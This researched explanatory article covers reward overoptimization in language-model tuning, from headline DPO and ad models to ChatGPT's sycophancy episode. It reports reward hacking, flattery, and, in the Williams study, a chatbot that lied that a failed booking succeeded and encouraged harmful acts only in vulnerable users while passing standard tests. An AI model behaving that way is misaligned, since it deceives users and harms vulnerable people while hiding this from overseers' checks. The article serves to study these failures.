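Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) described their project in *Why it Works*, a working paper for the Marketing Science Institute. A later abstract, *From What Works to Why It Works*, has most of the figures. The team used 23,437 Upworthy headlines and, according to Sudhir's slides, collected the articles' text from the web.

Besides overusing "shocking", the tuned model wrote more hyperbole and used a narrower vocabulary. According to the slides, it overused the five most common words and stopped using words outside the top 500. The slides also show that standard DPO made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common. The abstract gives a figure of 62 times for "shocking", so the figures in the abstract and slides come from either different measures or different runs.

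The table shows how strong a preference would produce such a jump for several values of β, since the abstract doesn't give one. The calculations assume an ideal tuned model and headlines that differ only in whether they contain "shocking".

| β | How often "shocking" would have to win to go from 0.7% to 43.7% |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 91% |

With a low β, the word could end up in almost half of the headlines even if its advantage is modest and it loses nearly two tests in five.

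The KL divergence wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem either. Raising one word's frequency from 0.7% to 43.7% requires a divergence of only about 1.5. Having the reference model write 25 drafts, as many as Upworthy required of its writers, and keeping the highest-scoring one can produce a divergence of up to about 2.3. Even with a limit on total divergence, nearly all of it could come from one word.

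### Noise, a shortcut or a real preference?

The abstract calls the result reward hacking, but the frequency of "shocking" doesn't show what the model exploited. Headlines with the word may have won by luck, they may have had something else that readers liked, or the word itself may have drawn more clicks.

Luck is a good explanation for a word's high win rate only if the word was rare in the training data. If "shocking" made no difference and appeared in only one headline of each of 20 pairs, it would still have about a 13% chance of winning at least 13 of them. With 500 such pairs, it would almost never win 62% or more. But a vocabulary has thousands of rare words, so some are bound to win often by chance. Noise in the other pairs mostly weakens the effect, because randomly mislabeled winners pull a word's win rate toward 50%.

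A *shortcut* is a feature that a model relies on because it correlates with success, even though it doesn't cause it. If Upworthy's writers saved "shocking" for headlines that also revealed a surprising fact, the surprise rather than the word might have won the clicks. DPO could then teach the model to write "shocking" in headlines for stories with no surprise. Random assignment of whole headlines doesn't prevent this. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar, 2025) shows that reward models can fail in related ways and that methods based on causal reasoning can make them more robust.

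The preference may also be partly real. The advantage of negative words held up in new data, and "shocking" often has a negative sense. But the average effect was small, and fearful words slightly lowered clicks, so "shocking" may not work well everywhere.

The most likely explanation seems to be that the word had a small advantage, either its own or due to other features that appeared with it, and tuning amplified it. Researchers could check whether luck played a role by computing the word's win rate in tests that the model never trained on. To distinguish a shortcut from a real preference, they would need an experiment that varies only that word, as Peters and colleagues did with numerals.

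Even if readers really did prefer headlines with the word "shocking", that wouldn't justify using it in 44 of every 100 headlines. Upworthy's tests measured how people reacted to the word amid the site's usual mix of headlines, so they can't show how people would react after seeing it all day.

### Giving the model hypotheses about why headlines win

Wang and colleagues' remedy adds a block of written hypotheses, which they call K, to the tuning. Examples include opening a curiosity gap, building the headline around a protagonist, and choosing details that matter to the audience. K comes from the test data in three steps:

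1. A reasoning model looks at a small batch of preference pairs and proposes reasons why the winners won.
2. The researchers measure how each hypothesis affects the quality of generated headlines across the full training data.
3. A search over combinations of hypotheses picks the best set, which then conditions the tuning.

The paper describes β as limiting how far the model moves and K as limiting where it moves. K could plausibly help by giving the model other ways to make winning headlines more likely. If K already calls for a protagonist and specific details, the model can follow those suggestions more closely instead of relying on a stock word.

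Human evaluators preferred the hypothesis-guided headlines 38% of the time, those from standard tuning 31.5% of the time (p < 0.001), and neither the rest of the time. When they chose one of the two, they picked the hypothesis-guided headline about 55% of the time. The method also reduced clickbait, hyperbole and the loss of vocabulary without targeting any of them directly.

The gains were largest when training data was scarce. Sudhir's slides report much higher "engagement performance" with just 25% of the tests, and give the untuned model's headlines catchiness scores of only 12% to 25%.

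The raters' preference is useful evidence, but it can't replace a live click test. The students and professional writers in earlier studies couldn't tell which headlines had won, so raters may well prefer headlines that get fewer clicks. They may also be judging a valuable quality that clicks don't measure, such as whether a headline sounds credible.

It would also be a stretch to say that the model has learned why headlines work. A hypothesis is included in K if it improves the generated headlines, which it could do even if it were wrong about readers. For example, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias found that curiosity gaps, which withhold detail, helped in some Upworthy tests and hurt in others.

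Wang and colleagues hope that hypotheses will generalize better than patterns in the data. In *Words That Work*, Batista and Ross also used a language model to generate hypotheses about engaging text, including one that mentioning GIFs or videos affects engagement. Such mentions significantly raised engagement in one domain and significantly lowered it in another. A publisher would therefore need to check K against its own tests before relying on it.

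### Can a penalty keep clickbait out?

A more obvious remedy is to subtract points for clickbait. Wang and colleagues compared their method with this penalty, advice from human experts, a language model's own knowledge and four other hypothesis generators. None of these improved every measure at once.

The DPO formula suggests that a model penalized for clickbait could still learn to favor clickbait words that the detector misses. If β is 0.1 and "shocking" has a reward advantage of 0.47 (a 62% win rate), a penalty of 0.47 would cancel that advantage. But the odds of the model using an undetected synonym with the same advantage would still rise about 110-fold. Facebook's phrase filter had a similar weakness.

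Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) apply the penalty while the headline is being written, in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*. The language model itself stays unchanged. For each possible next word, the system calculates

score = language model's log-probability + λ₁ × engagement score − λ₂ × clickbait score

An editor could raise λ₂ to get more restrained headlines. Two smaller models supply the engagement and clickbait scores. To train them, the team took Reuters headlines as neutral examples and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one with up to three clickbait tactics. The clickbait scorer separated neutral headlines from clickbait almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

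That result is weaker than it sounds, because the scorer only had to recognize one model's imitation of clickbait. Some of the imitations were also poor. When asked to create a curiosity gap from a headline about the US debt limit, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the White House budget chief "reveals shocking delay in debt limit", which adds hype but withholds hardly any information.

Aperstein and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes headlines more restrained, but their evidence is a handful of examples, some of which suggest the opposite. One original headline reported that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million Pentagon contract. Without the penalty, the system produced a headline asking what was behind the Pentagon's $450 million investment. With the penalty, it produced "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", which leaves out the amount and insinuates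 a scandal. The team leaves human ratings and real engagement data to future work.

Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) propose a different safeguard in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*. Their method sorts past texts into a few strategies and learns which one works best in each situation. The unchanged generator then writes drafts until one fits the chosen strategy.

This strictly limits how common any word can become. If the method uses only strategies that make up at least 10% of the generator's drafts, no word can become more than ten times as common, so "shocking" could rise from 0.7% to 7% at most. But the generator might have written any of these headlines anyway, so the method can't produce a new way of writing. Schweisthal and colleagues report consistent improvements over the unchanged generator in their text-generation experiments.

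### Training on engagement data without experiments

Most companies have far more records of how published text performed than they have randomized tests. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) finds that these records can be useful for tuning a model, but training on them directly can teach it false patterns.

Suppose celebrity stories average a 3.0% click rate and policy stories 1.0%. A "shocking" headline on a celebrity story gets 2.9%, and a plain headline on a policy story gets 1.2%. The "shocking" headline looks better by raw click rate, even though it did slightly worse than the average for its subject and the plain headline did better than the average for its own.

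Loghmani's method, DeconfoundLM, removes the effect of such known influences from the reward before tuning. In simulations, it recovered the true causes better than methods that ignored those influences or handled them naively. But it can only remove influences that somebody has identified and recorded. If editors wrote more dramatic headlines for stories they expected to do well, and nobody recorded those expectations, the bias would remain.

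Pairs from a properly randomized headline experiment avoid this problem, but the "shocking" result shows that a model can still go wrong with such data.

### How model-written headlines do with real readers

The largest set of live results comes from Chartbeat, which compared headline tests with and without AI suggestions from January through June 2025. In tests with AI suggestions, the AI headlines won 27% of the time and the original headlines won 26%.

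| Average lift | AI-assisted | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, winning headlines only | 55% | 50% |
| Clicks, all tests | 32% | 6% |
| Engaged clicks, winning headlines only | 68% | 54% |
| Engaged clicks, all tests | 38% | 7% |

A click counts as engaged if the visitor then actively reads for a while. The winning AI headlines gained more in engaged clicks than in clicks overall, which is the opposite of what you'd expect if they had won by misleading people.

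The AI suggestions may not explain the gap between 32% and 6%, because nobody randomly decided which stories got them. Newsrooms that used them may have tested more headlines per story, or saved them for stories whose first headline was weak. Users also had to mark AI headlines themselves, so some of the labels may be wrong. Looking only at winning headlines also inflates the measured lifts, because luck helped some of them win. The near-tie in win rates is a fairer comparison, since the AI and original headlines competed on the same stories. It suggests that AI suggestions chosen by editors are about as good as the originals.

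Other live experiments are less informative about news headlines. *HLLM-Creator* (2025) reports a randomized test of personalized ad titles on the Chinese video app Douyin, where the comparison group already included AI-written titles. Brottrager (2025) registered an experiment, *AI in the Newsroom*, that randomly assigns readers of a regional newspaper to articles written by journalists, language models or both together, and measures clicks and later engagement. Because the experiment varies who wrote the article, it won't isolate the effect of the headline.

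Google has also replaced publishers' headlines with AI-written ones in Discover, its personalized feed. Search Engine Journal reports that Google called this a small experiment in December 2025, but by January 2026 was calling it a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction". A satisfied user may not know that a headline is wrong. The Decoder cites an Ars Technica headline that warned readers not to expect Valve's Steam Machine to be priced like a console. Google replaced it with the false headline "Steam Machine price revealed".

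None of these tests compares standard DPO with hypothesis-guided tuning. A publisher could compare them in ordinary headline experiments by having each model write one headline per story. If headlines differ as much as Upworthy's did, about 65 average-sized tests would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in clicks between the two models. A longer trial could also show whether an early advantage for "shocking" lasts once readers have seen it many times.

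## When does pushing harder on a learned reward make the real result worse?

A model that writes "shocking" in 44% of its headlines has optimized much harder for its training signal than an editor who picks the best of five. Whether that makes the text worse depends on the kind of error in the score. With some kinds, harder optimization keeps improving the text, though by less than the score predicts. With others, the text improves for a while and then gets worse.

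### Disappointment and decline

In the simplest case, a text's score is its true value plus an error. In *best-of-n*, someone writes n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose true values and errors follow separate bell curves of the same width. By the shrinkage formula used earlier for headlines, half of the winner's lead is then real, however many drafts there are. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that errors of this kind can't make the true value fall as the score rises.

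Now suppose the scores are exact except for one text in 1,000, which gets 10 extra points because of a quirk unrelated to quality. The table compares the two kinds of error. One point is one standard deviation of true value, and a random draft is worth 0 on average.

| Drafts | Winner's score, bell-curve errors | Winner's true value, bell-curve errors | Winner's true value, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
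| 5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

The rare errors do little harm in a small search. But 1,000 drafts will usually include at least one with the quirk that triggers the error, and that draft gets the top score whatever its quality. The top-scoring draft of 3,000 is therefore worse than the top-scoring draft of five. In a still larger search, many drafts have the quirk, and choosing by score can again find the best of those.

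If the quirk also made a text two points worse, the winner among 3,000 drafts would be about one point worse than a random draft.

### How much pressure is a choice among five headlines?

The number of drafts measures pressure only when somebody is choosing among drafts. KL divergence also works for training. If scores never tie, the winner's position u in the ranking of all possible texts (0 for the worst, 1 for the best) has density nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

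KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Choosing the best of five comes to 0.8 nats, and the best of 1,000 to 5.9.

Researchers often treat this formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model can write only two texts, each equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as the number of drafts increases. The formula is close when drafts rarely repeat, which should be true of headlines.

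Best-of-n also can't make any kind of text more than n times as common. The untuned model wrote "shocking" in 0.7% of its headlines. Picking the best of five would raise that to 3.5% at most, even if a headline with the word always beat those without it. Reaching the tuned model's 43.7% would take at least 82 drafts per story.

Repeated selection adds up, however. If each round's drafts resemble the previous round's winners and the scoring stays the same, five rounds of choosing among five drafts are equivalent to one choice among 3,125, or about 7 nats. A fixed reward model makes the same mistakes in every round. Headline tests use new readers, so the random errors change each time, but any consistent mismatch between clicks and what readers value remains.

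### Which errors make things worse?

The rare quirk is a mild example of an error with extreme values. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as their size increases. They proved that selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields texts no better than average if such errors are unrelated to true value and true value has a much lighter tail. This happens because nearly all of the top scores come from huge errors.

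Limiting the KL divergence doesn't prevent this. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one text in a billion. A model that learned to produce them in one text in 1,000 would raise its average score by 1.5 with a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats, without any improvement in true value. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same spread, the same increase would require a divergence of 1.5 nats.

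Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. A targeted search for high-scoring strings found only very improbable ones. Using the best of them 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by about 0.02. A better search might find a worse case, but this is fair evidence that heavy tails aren't the usual problem.

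They suspect instead that the error depends on the true value. Gao and colleagues give an example. If longer answers were better in all the examples people compared, a reward model may learn to reward length. Training can then keep making answers longer after the extra length stops helping.

A toy version shows the shape of the resulting curve. Let x be an answer's length, in standard deviations above the usual length. The score is x, but the true value is x − x²/4, which is highest at x = 2. Raising the average length by m costs m²/2 nats. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true value is

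√2 × d − d²/2

The gain peaks at 2 nats and is back to zero at 8, while the score rises throughout.

Choosing the highest-scoring texts can miss the best ones even when the scoring errors average zero at every level of quality. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, the scores are exact for very good and very bad texts but noisy for middling ones. If the noise is large enough, the highest scores all go to middling texts.

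Bell curves aren't always safe either. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let true value and error be correlated. Call their variances a and b and their covariance c. Among texts with scores above some very high threshold m, the average true value is then close to

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They assume that true value varies more than the error, which keeps this fraction positive. If the error varies more, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, true value falls by a quarter of a point with each extra point of score, from the start.

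A scoring error that adds the same number of points to every headline for a story does no harm, because the winner stays the same. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that a system's vulnerability depends on where the scoring errors are as well as how far the system has moved from its starting point.

### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, measured the rise and fall in a controlled setting. Having people judge every text would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of texts, and the team kept 10% of them for testing. They used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized language models against those. The gold model then scored the language models' outputs.

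The gold score first rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted it well, where d is again the square root of the KL divergence:

- best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how useful the reward model is at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors take over. Their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the other peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for searches of up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 drafts.

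The best-of-n formula has the same form as the toy example about length. This doesn't prove the cause was the same, but Gao and colleagues also attribute most of the decline to reward models failing on texts unlike their training data.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score declined more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

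Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the text and to make it worse. A given number of nats therefore has different effects under the two methods, which also limits how far the 0.8 nats of a headline test can be compared with training.

### What has later work confirmed?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits direct preference optimization, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgments. Quality still declined after correcting for length, so length can't have been the only trait that training pushed too far.

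*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) found a decline on problems with known answers, which require no stand-in for people. A small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each grade-school math problem, and a reward model picked one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% as the number of answers rose to 512. On a set of harder reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

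Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. M comparisons involve at most 2M texts, and the data contain no information about the rest. If a fraction p of texts are relevant to a given request, and true values have standard deviation σ, then with a divergence budget of K nats

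gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The ceiling rises very slowly. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 38%.

The tests used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The pattern held even when random noise changed a third of the labels.

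Theoretical work also addresses why a limited search can help when an unlimited one does harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves what it calls Goldilocks' law. When information about what people want is limited, a sufficiently capable system that maximizes an imperfect reward does worse than an uninformed one, but a sufficiently constrained system can do better. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which best-of-n's shortfall grows with the square root of the number of drafts.

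### Which remedies help?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe the decline as a form of the winner's curse and avoid it by tuning the number of drafts to stop at the peak. Their method needs true ratings for some texts, because the score alone doesn't show where the peak is. They also state that as the number of drafts grows, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This can't hold for every kind of error, because in the rare-error example above the true reward turns down at around 150 drafts and up again at around 2,500.

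Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests letting the KL budget, which limits how far the model drifts from its starting point, grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early and didn't produce better text at a given divergence.

Yu and colleagues tried penalizing unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, then subtracted points from answers with large prediction errors. With all 512 answers to choose from, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on the math problems and from 1.7% to 11.0% on the harder reasoning problems. On the reasoning problems, though, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1%. For headlines, such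 a penalty could also remove an unusual headline that would have tripled the clicks.

**Averaging several reward models.** *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that averaging k unbiased reward models closes the gap to the ideal result at a rate of 1/√k. Real reward models share many mistakes, though. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how many independent judges a panel of J is worth when the correlation between their errors is ρ:

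J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In their data, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.56 between judges, and at that level even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than two independent judges. On math problems, panels of five inflated the winning answer's score less than single judges did and picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often.

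**Collecting fresh labels.** Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, labeled new outputs and retrained the reward model in each of four rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. The decline shrank but didn't disappear, and most methods gained little after the third round. Keeping all the old labels and restarting each round from the original language model worked best. When training continued from the previous round's model, the model never recovered once it had overoptimized.

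Gao and colleagues had predicted that k rounds would add βd log k to the gain, which also implies that each new round helps less than the last. But they assumed that each round builds on the one before, the approach that did worst in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

### How much of this applies to headlines?

| Theory | Evidence from headlines | How firm is the link? |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's score overstates its true value | Click counts are noisy enough for this to happen | Follows from the arithmetic, though no published study has retested Upworthy's winners |
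| Heavy-tailed errors make high scores worthless | The true differences in clicks have heavy tails, while the counting noise doesn't | Measured, and it favors headline testing |
| Pushing one trait too far causes a decline | Paying writers for clicks made them leave out facts | The loss is measured, but a rise followed by a fall is an inference |
| Light pressure does limited harm | Winning headlines gained nearly as much in clicks followed by reading as in all clicks | Inference from averages |
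| Repeated pressure adds up | News headlines became more like Upworthy's | Inference, with several other possible causes |
| Training can go past the peak | Tuning made "shocking" about 60 times as common | The change is measured, but a loss of clicks is an inference |

In Upworthy's tests, the real differences between headlines have a heavy tail, which makes a very large lead more believable. But a very high score from a learned reward deserves less trust if the reward's errors have the heavier tail.

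Noisy labels are also unlikely to be the main danger in training on headline tests. By the earlier estimates, roughly a fifth of the labels from average Upworthy tests would be wrong, and Aouad and colleagues saw the same growth pattern even when a third of the labels were changed. Collecting more clicks on the same headlines would remove this noise, but it wouldn't help a reward model score kinds of headlines that nobody has tested.

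### Where does the comparison fail?

An editor measures readers' reactions to the exact headline that will run, while a reward model only predicts reactions to text that people may not have read yet. An unusual headline whose predicted score is too high would probably lose a live test, but in training that score still counts as success.

A language model can also combine words in far more ways than Upworthy's tests covered, since every arm in those tests was something a person had written and an editor was willing to publish. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model step by step toward whatever scores well. With no editor reviewing the results, they may not resemble the headlines people wrote.

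Researchers understand the noise in a headline test much better than the errors in a reward model. They can estimate the noise from the number of clicks and reduce it by adding readers. Scoring a headline again with the same reward model normally gives the same mistaken score. Comparing several models reveals only the errors they don't share, and Afrin and Shihab proved that judges' scores alone can't identify an error that all the judges share. Identifying a shared error takes outside evidence, such as a known correct answer or the reactions of real readers.

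Headline tests also include nothing like a system that manipulates its own scoring. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this and warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

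## What has happened when chatbots and advertising models were tuned on user reactions?

Companies have trained language models on the reactions of real users, and researchers have trained them on the reactions of simulated users. The case closest to headline testing is an advertising model at Meta, which was trained on clicks and then got more clicks in a live experiment.

### An advertising model trained on clicks

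When advertisers write a Facebook ad, a language model can suggest other versions of the text. The advertisers choose up to five versions to run per ad, and Meta's software favors the ones that do best. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained one such model, AdLlama, on click-through rates.

The data used to train AdLlama was much like data from headline tests. Advertisers had often run several human-written texts with the same image and target audience, and the researchers turned the results into about 7 million preference pairs. They trained a reward model on these pairs, then tuned AdLlama against it with reinforcement learning. Besides the usual KL divergence penalty, they added a length penalty because the model otherwise wrote texts that were too long.

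The reward model picked the text with the higher click rate in only about 57% of new pairs. Noise probably explains some of its mistakes. Each text had at least 2,000 impressions. At a 3% click rate, 2,000 impressions produce 60 clicks, so the measured difference between two such texts has a standard error of about 18% of the click rate. Meta's software may also have shown the two versions to different kinds of people. But random errors partly cancel over millions of pairs, and even this weak reward model improved the ads.

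For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate selected ads. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from 0.7% to 13%, so even with this many advertisers, the true gain could be tiny or large.

Part of the gain may have come from advertisers running more versions of their ads. Those with AdLlama ran 19.9 versions on average, compared with 16.8 in the other group, though both groups created about the same number of ads. Extra versions give Meta's software more to choose from, which could raise clicks even if the texts were no better.

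The experiment measured clicks, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge are a proxy for purchases. It didn't measure purchases themselves, which are rarer and therefore noisier. If purchases per click fell by more than 6.3%, advertisers would have sold less despite the extra clicks. The team also didn't report whether the ads' claims were true, and left open whether the ads became less creative or more alike.

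Training AdLlama also led to the decline described in the previous section. The reward score kept rising, but the text eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. People have no obvious reason to click on repetitive ads, so AdLlama was probably exploiting flaws in the reward model. The team chose an earlier version of AdLlama using a small set of human ratings and a second reward model trained on different data. The second model could expose errors the first had learned from its own data, but both were trained on clicks, so neither could show whether the ads that drew clicks also led to purchases.

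*RELATE* (2026) describes a later system for writing ads. Its reward combines creative quality, diversity and the conversion rate, which is how often people go on to take the action the advertiser wants. That is closer to the advertiser's goal than clicks alone.

### How thumbs-up ratings helped make ChatGPT a flatterer

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

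OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

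Suppose, for example, that the original reward takes 1 point off a flattering answer, and three changes each add 0.4 points back. With any two of the changes, a flattering answer still loses 0.2 points. With all three it gains 0.2, and training starts to encourage flattery. Testing each change separately would miss the problem.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But these tests relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which training had also rewarded, so the good results were weak evidence that the model had improved in other ways.

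Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the standard pre-release checks didn't measure it. OpenAI followed the users' reactions and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The second account promised to:

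- test for sycophancy before each release
- block a release over behavior problems even when user tests look good
- sometimes let volunteers try a model early

Neither account shows whether these steps would have caught the April update.

The main problem seems to have been that what people liked in the moment differed from what was good for them. Noise in the ratings is a poor explanation, since about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and could supply plenty of them. How much the thumbs-up signal contributed is less clear, because OpenAI didn't publish the signal's weight in the reward or a comparison with the same model trained without it.

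Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was a concern across the industry and had no easy fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes a later New York Times investigation, which found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The April update lasted only a few days, so it can't be assumed to have caused these cases. Without a comparison group, it's also impossible to tell from these cases how much training on user reactions contributed.

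### Do people reward the answers they say they want?

The qualities people say they want in a chatbot can differ from the ones they reward. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared the two using PRISM, a public collection of chatbot conversations from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first said how important seven qualities were to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then rated 29,347 answers on a scale from 1 to 100, usually comparing several models' answers to the same question.

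They found that length, which the survey hadn't asked about, had the strongest influence on ratings. Answers one standard deviation longer got ratings 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for other features and for which model wrote the answer. The same increase in lists and headings went with ratings 1.9 points higher, and the same increase in refusals or disclaimers went with ratings 2.1 points lower. Cautious phrases made almost no difference, even though participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

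People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. These answers may often be both, but a reward model trained on such ratings could learn to reward length itself, as in the previous section's example. AdLlama's length penalty guards against this, but developers can only write such a penalty for a feature that someone has noticed.

Chen and colleagues didn't vary length experimentally, so some of its apparent benefit may come from what the longer answers contained. When participants compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation, the estimate fell to 1.8 points.

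People's stated priorities hardly predicted which computer-countable features they rewarded. For example, people who cared more about safety didn't clearly give more credit for cautious phrases. But such phrases are a poor measure of safety, and people didn't perceive answers with more of them as safer. The link was much clearer when the researchers measured each model's strengths by how other participants perceived them. People who valued a quality gave higher ratings to models that others thought were good at it.

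Specific requests were more useful. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations cared less about length when they rated later ones.

General questions also hide disagreements about what words like "truthfulness" mean. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyzed 1,500 written answers from the same collection. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. But some people who wanted truthfulness meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views.

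Even with these problems, it isn't better to ignore people's choices and rely on what they say. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) found in an experiment that as few as two of a person's choices predicted their preferences as well as instructions they had written for an AI. When asked which method to use, participants often picked the less accurate one. Choices are less reliable when people can't judge what they are choosing, as when a long answer sounds convincing but is wrong.

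### Can a model learn which users to manipulate?

Unlike a headline in a randomized test, a chatbot can adapt to what each user writes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which predates the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested where this could lead. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

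Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip but got an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use when users wanted approval for them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users likely to reward such encouragement. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users such encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice.

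A test of average ratings would favor this model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of all users approve of a careful chatbot, but only 20% of the vulnerable ones do, and that vulnerable users are 2% of the total. If this model raises approval among the vulnerable to 90% and changes nothing for the rest, overall approval rises by 1.4 percentage points. The average would not show that the increase comes entirely from harmful advice.

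Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users. Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards:

- **Adding safety examples to the training data.** Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior. They did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence.
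- **Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data.** This often helped, but not enough. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead discouraged people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The researchers programmed some simulated users to reward harmful advice, so the results show what training can do if some users behave that way, but not how many real users would. The model correctly learned what those users rewarded, so its harmful advice came from a mismatch between what they rewarded and what was good advice, not from noise in their reactions.

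Chen and colleagues found that individual preferences were hard to learn from real ratings. Adding personal information improved their predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general improved them by 1.11 points. This is only mildly reassuring, because most participants had just a few conversations, the study didn't focus on vulnerable people, and an average across all users could miss a strong effect on a few.

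### Does winning over an audience cost accuracy?

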